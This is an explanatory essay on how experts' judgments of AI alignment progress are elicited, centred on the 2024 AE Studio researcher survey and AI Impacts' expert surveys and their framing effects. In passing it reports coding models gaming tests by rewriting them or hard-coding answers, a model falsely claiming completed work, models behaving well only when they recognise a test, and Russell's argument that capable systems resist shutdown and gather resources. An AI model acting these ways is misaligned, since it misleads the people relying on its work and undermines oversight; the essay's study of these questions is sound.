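# Asking experts how much progress AI alignment research has made

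## What "alignment progress" means, and how expert judgments of it are collected

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Present systems already fail at this in small ways. Suppose a programmer asks a coding model for a program that passes a set of automatic tests, but the tests contain a mistake, so no correct program can pass them. The programmer would want to hear about the mistake. Some models instead rewrite the tests, or write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers, which leaves the programmer with a useless program that passes the tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites the developers' own figures for impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat the tests 45%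 of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported in 29% of samples that it had completed the task.

The phrase "AI alignment" dates from the mid-2010s, and researchers at companies, universities and government institutes now work on the problem. There is no agreed measure of their progress, so people who want to know how much they have made ask those who should have an informed opinion. Expert elicitation means collecting such opinions by a set procedure, as evidence on a question that nobody can yet settle by measurement.

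Two experts who report progress may mean different things by it. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three goals that machine-learning papers call alignment. The first is reliability, which means the system does the task its user sets. The second concerns the effects of deployed systems on society, such as misinformation or entrenched bias. The third is avoiding takeover, which means keeping a very capable future system from pursuing aims contrary to human interests and escaping human control. Progress on one goal can leave another no closer, or set it back. Training a chatbot to make fewer false statements improves its reliability, but a researcher worried about takeover may see no advance, or even a step backwards, if the training makes the system more competent without any matching safeguard.

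The word "solved" is about as loose. In the opening essay of a series on alignment, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith counts the problem as solved once people have built superintelligent agents (AI vastly better than any human expert at nearly every cognitive task), can safely use their main abilities, and have not lost control along the way. His standard, which he notes is lower than some other people's, does not require a method that keeps working for still more powerful systems, or safety that lasts forever. Someone who requires those things will put the solution later than Carlsmith would, even if the two agree about all existing research.

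Many of the questions also mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the term's ambiguity as a bottleneck for the field. Definitions differ, and Jha and colleagues quote two. In OpenAI's charter, AGI means systems that act with a high degree of autonomy and do most paid work better than people can. Researchers at Google DeepMind call a system "competent AGI" when it equals the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The DeepMind definition seems easier to meet, so an expert who has it in mind will probably name an earlier year.

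### Five questions that are easy to run together

Someone who asks how alignment research is going could want to know any of these:

- How hard is the problem?
- How much of the necessary work have researchers done so far?
- How fast is the work advancing now?
- Will researchers finish before AGI arrives?
- How likely is a disaster?

An answer to one of these questions settles little about the others. In the July 2026 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, said that alignment is probably solvable given enough time. He also said that people will not solve it in time, and that he thinks a loss of control is more likely than not under present race conditions. These answers are consistent because his median estimate is that AI research will be fully automated by the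 end of 2028, and he doubts that even a decade would be enough for human researchers working without AI help.

Someone can also believe, without contradiction, that alignment research has achieved almost nothing and that disaster is unlikely, perhaps because they expect AGI to be a century away or expect governments to ban dangerous systems. Carlsmith says that if nobody builds superintelligent agents at all, people have "avoided" the problem without solving it.

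Questions about the pace of progress are also ambiguous unless they specify a standard of comparison. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), whose graphs plot his intuitions, the computer scientist Boaz Barak holds that models have become more aligned by several measures as they have become more capable, but that the improvement falls short of what the rising stakes require. A respondent with his views could fairly answer either yes or no to the question "Is alignment research making good progress?"

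### Why people ask

Much of the interest in alignment progress comes from proposals to slow AI down. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, called for delaying superintelligence to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported Kokotajlo's argument that a delay gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems that superintelligence brings. For alignment, the value of an extra year before AGI depends on how much progress researchers make in it.

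In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) modelled a trade-off for people alive today. Waiting to launch superintelligence lowers the risk that the launch goes wrong, but people die of age and disease in the meantime. In his model, a short wait is enough if safety work cuts the risk very quickly. If safety work hardly cuts the risk at all, waiting achieves little, so an early launch is again best, unless the starting risk is so high that it is best never to launch. The best wait is longest when safety work cuts the risk at a rate between these extremes. Two people who agree on today's danger could therefore disagree about a pause only because they disagree about the rate of safety progress.

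In most of machine learning, researchers can look up the rate of progress. For example, people who design model architectures try to lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and they agree that a lower number usually means progress. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, points out in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* that alignment has no comparable measure. He thinks this is one reason researchers defer to a small group of thought leaders, who do not all agree with each other. If many survey respondents take their view of the field from the same few people, the survey collects fewer independent judgments than it has respondents.

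Bowkis and colleagues give the main reason nobody has built a standard measure of alignment progress. Researchers want to know how a very capable system would behave where it could do serious harm, but they cannot safely put it there. They have to study stand-ins, such as honesty tests or weaker models with planted flaws, and then judge how much the results tell them about the real case, which reasonable experts disagree about. The stand-ins have also become harder to trust. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), models can now often tell when they are being tested, so good behaviour during a test is weaker evidence about behaviour outside it. Researchers can still make progress on particular failures. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten of them, but it describes its benchmarks and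 auditing tools as proxies for misalignment in deployment, and its experiments did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) makes a more radical argument, that for sufficiently complex goals it is impossible in principle to measure exactly the gap between what a system pursues and what people really want. On this view, measuring the gap would require writing down exactly what people want, and anyone who could do that could use it to build a better training objective, which would remove much of the problem. That seems right about a single exact scale, but it doesn't rule out partial evidence, since the programmer with the useless program can tell that something went wrong without a formula for everything she values.

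Marks proposes a partial measure for one branch of the field: how often automated auditing agents find the flaws in a standard set of misaligned test models. A commenter replied that bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead people. Marks agreed with the principle but defended his metric. FAR.AI, in its summary of the *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), also names the need for reliable measurements as part of a theme running through the talks. Until researchers have such measurements, they have to rely on expert opinion.

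### Three ways of asking

The simplest format is the agreement item. Respondents read a statement, such as "Alignment research is advancing quickly", and rate it on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The result is the percentage of respondents who chose each answer. Such items are quick, and people who would refuse to name a probability will still answer them. But "somewhat agree" can't be converted into a number of years left, and averaging the answers as scores from 1 to 5 assumes that the steps between them are equal. Later events also can't show that a respondent was wrong unless the statement describes something checkable.

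Other surveys ask for probabilities or dates. The organiser can fix the year and ask for the chance ("How likely is it that researchers solve alignment by 2040?"), or fix the chance and ask for the year ("By what year is a solution 50% likely?"). Either answer gives one point on a curve showing how likely that person thinks a solution is by each year, and a few points let the organiser sketch the whole curve. These numbers can go into further calculations, including estimates of the value of an extra year. They can also look more exact than the thinking behind them, since a respondent may have made the figure up on the spot. Organisers tend to report the median, the middle answer, because a few extreme dates can distort the mean. If five people answer 2030, 2032, 2035, 2040 and 3000, the median is 2035 and the mean is about 2227.

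A forecasting platform, such as Metaculus or Manifold, collects many people's probabilities for what will happen by a given date and combines them. On Manifold, people trade on each question, and the market price serves as the probability. Participants can change their forecasts whenever they like, so a platform shows how opinion changes over time, unlike a single survey. Each question also needs resolution criteria, a written rule for judging the outcome. These criteria make the forecasts checkable, but the question writer must replace "alignment is solved" with something a judge could rule on. Participants also choose themselves, so they may include few alignment researchers.

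### Scoring a forecast, and two ways answers go wrong

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

The Brier score is a common way to score individual forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. The score for a 50% forecast is 0.25 either way. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all her questions.

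The squaring is there for a reason. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but states *p*. By her own lights she should expect to pay

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

She cannot change the last term, and the other term is smallest, at zero, when *p* equals *q*. Exaggerating therefore worsens her expected score, for example from 0.21 to 0.25 if she believes 70% but says 90%.

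The score also depends on how well a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones, which calibration doesn't measure. Suppose ten of twenty questions come out yes. A forecaster who says 50% to every question is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. Another says 90% to ten of the questions, nine of which come out yes, and 10% to the other ten, one of which comes out yes. She is also perfectly calibrated, but she gets a better score of 0.09. Assessing either skill takes many questions. An 80% forecast should miss one time in five, so a single miss proves very little. Whether researchers solve alignment before AGI is a single event, so evidence about the calibration of people who forecast it has to come mostly from their answers to other questions.

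Answers can also mislead for reasons unrelated to forecasting skill. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording or answer format rather than its subject. Someone who gives a 30% chance that researchers will solve alignment by 2040 should give a 70% chance that they won't. If they answer 50% when asked about failure, the wording has affected the answer. A selection effect is a distortion that arises because the people who answer differ from the group they are meant to represent. For instance, if worried researchers are more likely to open an email about AI risk, the replies will be more pessimistic than the field as a whole.

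## The 2024 survey that asked alignment researchers whether they were on track

In early 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, asked roughly 125 alignment researchers to rate the statement "Current alignment research is on track to solve alignment before we get to AGI" on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Most doubted it, and the most common answer was "somewhat disagree". But when AE Studio asked about significant progress rather than a solution, the same researchers were more hopeful than they expected their colleagues to be.

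AE Studio published the results in May 2024 in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. It also published the results of a parallel survey of about 250 effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, in the same piece.

### Who answered

AE Studio recruited nearly all the alignment respondents through a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work. The invitation, Cameron Berg's *Survey for alignment researchers* (2024), went up on 3 February and described an anonymous form that would take 5 to 10 minutes. A later version, AE Studio's *Survey for alignment researchers!*, raised the estimate to 10 to 15 minutes, though one reader reported taking 20 minutes and another 30. AE Studio offered to donate $40 for each alignment researcher who finished, to an AI safety organisation that the researcher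 chose. One reader asked whether somebody who had only taken an introductory course counted as an alignment researcher. AE Studio replied that the form had questions about this and encouraged anyone associated with alignment to take part.

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) lists the 24 organisations that respondents chose to name, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, the safety group Redwood Research, the evaluator METR and the training programme MATS. One respondent was enough to put an organisation on the list, so it doesn't show how many people came from the leading companies. Google DeepMind isn't on the list, but respondents didn't have to name their employer.

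About 18% of respondents, or some 22 people, said they led or helped lead an alignment organisation. Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved in alignment for two years or more.

In replies to readers, Berg said there were 124 respondents, but the donations account for only 93 eligible people. AE Studio's list has 37 people choosing AI Safety Camp, 26 choosing MATS, and 11, 8, 6 and 5 choosing four other organisations. At $40 each, their donations come to the $3,720 that Berg and colleagues report. So the other 31 respondents did not generate a donation.

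Two of AE Studio's rules probably explain the gap between donations and respondents. It counted alignment researchers as eligible only if they had grant funding at the time, and it stopped donating for answers that arrived after 9 March, although the form stayed open. Berg wrote that about 80% of the sample had some form of funding, which leaves about 25 people without any, so the funding rule could explain most of the gap. The survey of effective altruists has a similar gap, with 164 donations for about 250 respondents.

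### Doubts about a solution

The "on track" statement doesn't define AGI or set a standard for solving alignment, so two respondents who expected the same things to happen could still have answered it differently. Disagreeing with the statement also doesn't imply giving success a low probability. If every respondent had put the chance of solving alignment before AGI at 40%, they could all sensibly have disagreed, because they thought failure more likely than success. Nobody would have agreed with the statement, even though the average forecast was 40%.

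AE Studio later wrote in a public letter that fewer than one in ten of the "top alignment researchers" it surveyed believed that today's methods would solve the core problem. That figure is a share of respondents. AE Studio did not ask anyone for a probability, so the figure should not be read as a chance of success below 10%. The word "top" also fits poorly with a survey that was open to anyone associated with alignment.

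The uncertainty about eligibility hardly affects this result. Fewer than one in ten of the 124 people agreed, so at most 12 did. Even if all 12 were among the 93 eligible respondents, the share agreeing would be only 13%.

Respondents also generally disagreed that current research gives strong coverage of the plausible approaches to alignment. This concern is separate from the one about speed, because a field could cover few approaches and still succeed if one of them works, or explore every known approach and still run out of time. Together, the two answers suggest that many respondents thought the field was both too narrow and too slow, though AE Studio did not ask whether they thought it was slow because it was narrow.

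More than 60% agreed with a third statement, "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". A reader objected that the statement combined two policies, because a person could favour slower development but oppose a full stop. Berg accepted that the item can't separate the two. He said that AE Studio had wanted to learn whether researchers found the current pace of AI development acceptable, and that the "or" didn't matter for that purpose. That is a fair defence, but the result doesn't show that a majority supported a pause.

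The majority for a pause or slowdown is also less secure than the doubt about being on track. Another reader filtered the public data and reported that about 55% of respondents who had published a paper supported a pause or slowdown, compared with about 75% of those who had not. Eligibility could also matter. Of the 124 respondents, 75 (just over 60%) were supporters. In the most extreme case, if all 31 people without a donation were supporters, only 44 of the other 93 (47%) were.

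AE Studio also gave respondents standard personality and moral-values questionnaires. A simple classifier trained on the scores predicted their positions on alignment better than chance. The best predictor of answers to the pause item was how much a person valued individual liberty. Some of the disagreement about slowing AI may therefore come from differences in political values, and better evidence about alignment might not resolve it.

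### Hope for progress

AE Studio's write-up ends with an item on whether researchers will make significant progress on alignment before AGI arrives. Respondents were clearly more optimistic about this than they had predicted the community would be, but it is less certain how optimistic they were in absolute terms. AE Studio first wrote that researchers "actually are" hopeful, then weakened this in the next sentence to say that they were at least not pessimistic.

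A researcher can easily hold both views, just as an oncologist may expect significant progress against pancreatic cancer in the next twenty years without thinking that her field is on track to cure it. Solving alignment before AGI would involve significant progress, so progress is at least as likely as a solution and can be much more likely. A researcher who gives a 15% chance to a solution and a 75% chance to significant progress should disagree with the first statement and agree with the second.

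The "on track" statement is also about *current* research. A respondent who thinks today's approaches will fail can still hope that researchers will find better ones, particularly if there is time, and most respondents did not expect AGI within five years.

These answers leave much unresolved for anyone deciding whether to slow AI down. Significant progress might mean more reliable chatbots but no better protection against an AI takeover, and neither survey item measures the rate of progress.

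### What respondents thought their colleagues believed

AE Studio first asked respondents to rate statements of the form "I think X". Then, more unusually, it asked them to rate statements of the form "I think the alignment community as a whole believes X", and compared the two sets of answers.

| Topic | Respondents' own views | Their predictions of the community's views |
|---|---|---|
| Promise of research directions | Evaluations and interpretability highest, theory lowest | Much the same ranking |
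| AGI within five years | Most did not expect it | The community expects it |
| Alignment and capabilities work | Compatible | Incompatible |
| Significant progress before AGI | Hopeful, or at least not pessimistic | Less hopeful |
| Making alignment more multidisciplinary | More than 55% in favour | Lukewarm |

Respondents predicted the field's research preferences well. They were most enthusiastic about evaluations, which test what models can and will do, and interpretability, which studies what happens inside them. Next came practical work on current kinds of model, such as removing deception or editing a model's behaviour. They were less keen on using AI to solve alignment, and least keen on theory, such as designs for provably safe systems. To compare these ratings with the predictions, AE Studio gave each answer between −2 points ("very unpromising") and +2 ("very promising") and added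 up the points. The totals are convenient but hide disagreement, because a direction that half the field loves and half dismisses can get the same total as one that leaves everyone indifferent.

AE Studio calls the respondents "well-calibrated" on this point, but it means only that they accurately predicted their colleagues' opinions. The result is not evidence that they are well-calibrated in the forecasting sense.

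Most of the errors were in the same direction. Respondents thought their colleagues expected AGI sooner, were more suspicious of any work that might advance capabilities, and had less hope of progress than was actually the case. This looks more like pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view while believing that most of their group holds a different one. AE Studio instead compares its findings to the false consensus effect, the opposite mistake, in which people overestimate how many others share their views.

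One plausible cause is that respondents judged the community by its most prominent members. In the written comments, which AE Studio summarised with a language model, respondents described the field as small, insular and too heavily influenced by a few thought leaders. If those leaders are gloomier than most researchers, someone who reads them often will think the rest are gloomier than they are. AE Studio didn't test this explanation.

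Some of the mismatch could arise because each respondent could enter only one prediction. Suppose 60% of the community somewhat disagrees with a statement and 40% somewhat agrees. A respondent who knows this will probably predict "somewhat disagree". If everyone does the same, the predictions will look unanimous even though opinion is divided and nobody has made a mistake. AE Studio recognised this problem and suggested that a future survey could let people predict the whole distribution. The problem can't explain errors about which side the community leans towards, which AE Studio reports for both AGI timelines and capabilities work.

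The sample is a more serious worry. Respondents predicted the views of the whole alignment community, but AE Studio checked their predictions against the answers of the people who took its survey. If those people were not representative of the community, accurate predictions would look wrong.

There is some evidence from the survey of effective altruists that an unrepresentative sample can make respondents seem to misjudge their community. They rated global health and animal welfare above AI risk, but predicted that their community would put AI risk near the top. A critic then cited larger surveys in which committed effective altruists did favour AI risk. Berg noted that his respondents' predictions resembled the critic's 2020 results more closely than their own views did. He attributed the difference to the samples and the questions, and saw the predictions as a sign that the surprise was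 real. They could equally be a sign that respondents knew their community and AE Studio's sample didn't match it. Nobody has shown that the same thing happened with the alignment researchers, but until someone does a larger survey, the claim that they misjudge one another deserves less confidence than the claim that most of these 124 people doubted the field was on track.

Respondents generally rejected two statements about capabilities, "Advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals" and "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done". AE Studio interprets this to mean that they think capabilities are advancing so quickly that alignment work could add little to the speed. But almost any research has *some* probability of advancing capabilities, so a cautious researcher could reject the second statement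 merely because it would rule out nearly everything. Two respondents told AE Studio that the questions about capabilities were unclear.

### The argument for neglected approaches

AE Studio has a stake in how people interpret the survey. It specialises in what it calls neglected approaches to alignment, and it concluded that the doubts about the field lend "additional credence" to pursuing these approaches. It disclosed this interest and published *Alignment survey dashboard*, a repository with the anonymised answers and the code for its analysis tool, so others could check its interpretation.

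The answers on coverage do support AE Studio to some extent. If researchers think the field has left plausible approaches unexplored, that is a reason to explore more of them. The "on track" result is weaker support, because someone who thinks current research will not finish in time could want new approaches, more money for the existing ones, or a slower pace of AI development, which most respondents favoured.

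Respondents rated theory the least promising category of research, and AE Studio wrote that its own kind of work would probably fall under it. AE Studio suspects that researchers prefer evaluations and interpretability because these bring quick, measurable and prestigious results, and that the field has settled on a local optimum, the best option close at hand rather than the best overall. This may be true, but AE Studio is guessing at people's motives, and a simpler explanation is that respondents do find those directions more promising. AE Studio was right to add that a popularity ranking gives no reason to abandon theory, though a low ranking doesn't make an approach more likely to work either.

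### Objections to the sample

One LessWrong reader quit the survey partway through, finding it long and full of uninteresting required questions. The reader thought many people would ignore a survey from a little-known, for-profit organization new to the field. The reader also thought those who finished it probably valued their time less and were more junior than the phrase "alignment researcher" suggests.

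AE Studio answered with the list of organisations and said that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. It also valued the donation at roughly $160 per hour of a respondent's time, which it thought made the survey worth taking.

The reply shows that most respondents did work on alignment, but not how they differed from the researchers who ignored the post or abandoned the form. AE Studio can't calculate a response rate, because nobody knows how many researchers saw the link. AI Impacts can calculate one for its survey of machine-learning authors because it writes to a fixed list of people.

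The donation may have attracted some people more than others. One respondent said he had seen the survey in AI Safety Camp's online chat when the camp's funding was in doubt, and had filled it in to earn the $40 donation, though he was unsure that he counted as an alignment researcher. The camp received 37 of the 93 donations. Berg replied that the camp had appealed publicly for money, which might explain its popularity, and that only 7 of the 124 respondents said they were involved with it.

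AE Studio also reported that its key results held up when it excluded various groups of respondents. This is more reassuring about large distortions than small ones, because excluding a group as small as the 22 or so organisation leaders could reveal only a big difference.

Selection bias could have reversed the "on track" result only if researchers who didn't respond were far more confident than those who did. If one in ten respondents agreed that the field was on track, and respondents made up a quarter of the field, then about 63% of everyone else would have to agree to produce an overall majority. That seems unlikely, so the sample is probably good enough to show that most alignment researchers in early 2024 did not think the field was on track. But it can't support a precise percentage or settle questions on which opinion was more evenly split, such as support for a pause.

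### Since 2024

AE Studio does not appear to have repeated the survey. In November 2026 its website still gave the "fewer than one in ten" figure in the present tense and without a date. The phrase "today's methods" now suggests the methods of 2026, but the respondents answered in 2024.

Their opinions may well have changed since the survey. *No, alignment isn't solved*, a 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that some researchers now think most of the work is done. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work and expected current strategies to be enough. In January David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. The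 article argues, however, that some of the biggest problems remain far from solved. Two striking changes of mind also don't show what the average researcher thinks, and the risk Dalrymple estimated could fall for reasons other than a solution to alignment.

Some of the 2024 answers already look dated. The AGI question covered the five years to early 2029, and Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research falls within that period. Respondents were also fairly unenthusiastic about having AI solve alignment, but automated researchers have since made progress on some well-understood alignment failures.

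Newer polls can't show how far opinion has moved since the 2024 survey. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking*, for instance, reports on a 2026 panel of 14 researchers who rated different statements from those in the 2024 survey, on an 11-point scale. To measure a change, someone would have to give a similar group of people the 2024 statements with the same wording.

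## What machine-learning authors say, and how much the wording changes it

The largest surveys with questions about alignment go to machine-learning researchers in general, most of whom do not work on alignment. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 results are the latest available. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods in October 2025 that the 2024 results were coming soon, but AI Impacts does not appear to have published them.

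In the 2023 ESPAI survey, 57% of respondents considered alignment harder than other problems in AI, but that figure is little help in judging progress. The survey is more useful as evidence of how much wording can change experts' answers, because AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents different versions of some questions. Versions that look almost equivalent have produced forecasts decades apart.

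### Who takes part

AI Impacts surveys people who published at leading machine-learning venues in the previous year. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), it contacted about 4,271 authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 replied (17%). In 2023 it added four venues and tried to reach every author. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) that 18,459 of the email addresses worked and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. Each received $50 or an equivalent reward for about 16 minutes of work.

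To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gives most questions to only a random portion of the respondents. It also assigns alternative wordings at random. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in seniority, speciality and outlook, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the difference comes from the questions.

### Russell's problem

The alignment questions start from a short argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He argues that the danger from highly advanced AI comes from its ability to make good decisions in pursuit of a goal, not from consciousness. The goal may not match human values, which are very hard to define. A capable system will also try to stay in operation and gather resources, because both help with its task.

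Russell adds that when a system optimises an objective that covers only some of the relevant variables, it will often push the others to extreme values, so "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Suppose a system running a factory is told to raise output and cut costs, and its instructions don't mention the river next door. If dumping waste in the river saves even a little money, the system will dump as much as it can.

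Respondents read this argument and then said whether it points at an important problem. They also compared the problem with others in AI on how valuable it is to work on today and how hard it is. About 1,300 people answered each question in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). On importance, 41% chose "very important" and another 13% "among the most important problems in the field". On difficulty, 36% chose "harder" and 21% "much harder", while 13% thought the problem easier than others. Respondents were evenly split on the value of working on it today, with 31% thinking it more valuable than other problems, 30% less valuable and 39% equally valuable.

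These answers are compatible. A respondent may think that an important and difficult problem won't matter for decades, that nobody can get far with it until more advanced systems exist, or that enough people are already working on it. Those opinions imply very different things about the state of alignment research, and the survey question doesn't separate them.

The table compares the waves. The 2016 figures for importance and value come from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

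| Share of respondents who | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| thought the problem at least moderately important | about two thirds | 82% | 86% |
| thought it at least as valuable to work on today as other AI problems | about a third | 60% | 70% |
| thought it harder than other AI problems | lower than in 2022 | 57% | 57% |
| wanted society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

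Most of the change came between 2016 and 2022. After that, some of the strongest answers became less common. The share choosing "among the most important problems" fell from 21% to 13%, and the share choosing "much harder" fell from 26% to 21%.

### Could a change in rated hardness reveal progress?

The hardness question may not be a reliable gauge of progress, although one might expect respondents to rate alignment as less hard in each survey if researchers are gradually solving it.

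The answers hardly changed between 2022 and 2023. The fall in "much harder" matches a rise in "harder", from 31% to 36%. Scored from 1 to 5, the answers averaged 3.64 in 2022 and 3.62 in 2023. AI Impacts seems to have asked about half of its respondents the Russell questions, which would be roughly 270 people in 2022. With a sample of that size, chance alone could produce a five-point fall in one answer.

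A larger change would still be hard to interpret, because the question compares alignment with the rest of AI. Suppose that between two waves of the survey, researchers complete 20% of the remaining work on alignment and 40% of the remaining work on other problems. The ratio of remaining alignment work to other remaining work then rises by a factor of 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33. A well-informed respondent should therefore rate alignment as harder than she did last time, even though researchers have made progress on it.

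Something like this may have happened between 2016 and 2022, when the hardness rating rose. AI systems became much better at many other tasks in those years, and respondents' answers on importance show that they also came to take Russell's argument more seriously. Either change could have raised the rating, and both are more plausible explanations than six years of research having moved alignment backwards.

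The word "hard" also makes answers difficult to interpret. It can describe the problem itself rather than how much of it remains unsolved. Fermat's Last Theorem was still a hard problem after Andrew Wiles proved it. Research can also make a problem look harder by exposing difficulties that nobody had noticed. A researcher who discovers that models behave well only when they recognise a test has learned something valuable, but she might reasonably rate the problem as harder than before.

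Russell's argument describes a system that optimises an explicit objective. A respondent who thinks language models don't fit this description might change her rating for that reason alone, even if her view of how well anyone can control them hasn't changed.

Finally, each wave has different respondents, both because the survey expanded from two venues to six and because the people who publish at them change from year to year. The expansion probably matters little, since Grace and colleagues found that the NeurIPS and ICML authors in the 2023 sample held opinions very similar to those of the whole sample. In 2022 AI Impacts also contacted people who had completed earlier surveys, to form what it calls a matched panel. Such a panel can show whether people have changed their minds, which a comparison of two separate samples can't.

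### Dates that depend on the question

ESPAI has two ways of asking when machines will outperform people at everything. Some respondents forecast "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast "full automation of labour", which arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. AI Impacts told both groups to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

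Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and then averages the curves. The dates below are the years in which the averaged curve reaches 50%.

| Wave | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

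The order is strange because an occupation seems to consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, yet respondents put it much later in all three waves. In 2016, the typical respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance within 20 years, while the typical respondent asked about occupations gave full automation a 0.01% chance.

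This gap is not purely a framing effect, because the two sets of questions differ in substance. In the 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues point out that only the tasks group was told to assume that science continues without major disruption. The occupations group first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking through particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. Some respondents may also have associated jobs with physical work or, despite instructions not to, forecast when employers would adopt the machines. Grace and her co-authors say they don't know which explanation is right.

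A cleaner test uses the same event and changes only the form of the answer. Half of the respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance of the event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimate the chance that it will happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023, the estimated 50% point for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away (2040) in the first format and 34 years away (2057) in the second.

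The 2016 answers show the same effect without any curve-fitting. When AI Impacts asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, the median answer was 40 years away, but when it asked for the chance within 40 years, the median answer was 30%.

One possible cause is that asking for the year when the chance reaches 50% presupposes that it will. Sceptics can express their doubts more easily by giving low percentages for every date, although AI Impacts did accept "never" as an answer when it asked for a year. AI Impacts doesn't know which format is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight. The much-quoted date of 2047 therefore depends partly on that decision.

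Choices in the analysis can also matter. Small changes to the code and data cleaning moved the 2022 forecast from 2059 to 2060. In December 2024 AI Impacts published Ben Weinstein-Raun's reanalysis of the 2023 survey, with new charts and open-source code, so others can try different methods. That month it also published a report by Adamczewski (2024), *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Better analysis can't remove the framing effects, though, because they are in the raw answers.

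Keeping the wording constant should help with trends, since a bias that stays the same cancels out when two waves are compared. It helped to some extent between 2022 and 2023, when both dates moved closer, though one moved by 13 years and the other by 48. Between 2016 and 2022, the tasks date hardly changed while the occupations date moved 26 years further away. The occupations samples were small in those waves (97 and 202 people), so part of that shift may be noise. Even so, the two questions give different pictures of whether researchers came to expect faster or slower progress over those six years.

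### Naming the danger, and changing the scale

Wording also affected answers about catastrophe. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 1,321 respondents for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. It asked another 661 for the probability that human *inability to control* advanced AI causes the same outcome. The median was 10% and the mean 19.4%. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster.

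The 2022 survey had the same medians, but only about 150 people answered each version, and AI Impacts suggested that chance could explain the difference between versions. That is less plausible now, because the 2023 difference between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. AI Impacts also suggested the representativeness heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar picture. A machine escaping human control is a vivid picture of an AI disaster. Questions about alignment could easily trigger the same tendency, because most people picture a failure of alignment the same way.

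The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect in a 2023 report by Karger and colleagues, *Forecasting existential risks*. In its survey of 912 college graduates, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. The institute then surveyed members of the same sample again, this time giving them examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asking them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, a 750,000-fold difference, as *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out. Estimates of the risk from AI also differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, according to Grace and colleagues.

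The follow-up introduced both the examples and the new scale, so it can't show which had the greater effect. It also doesn't show that the lower figure is better. A respondent who answers 1 in 15 million is putting the chance that humanity ends this century at a fiftieth of the lightning figure, and she may not have intended that either.

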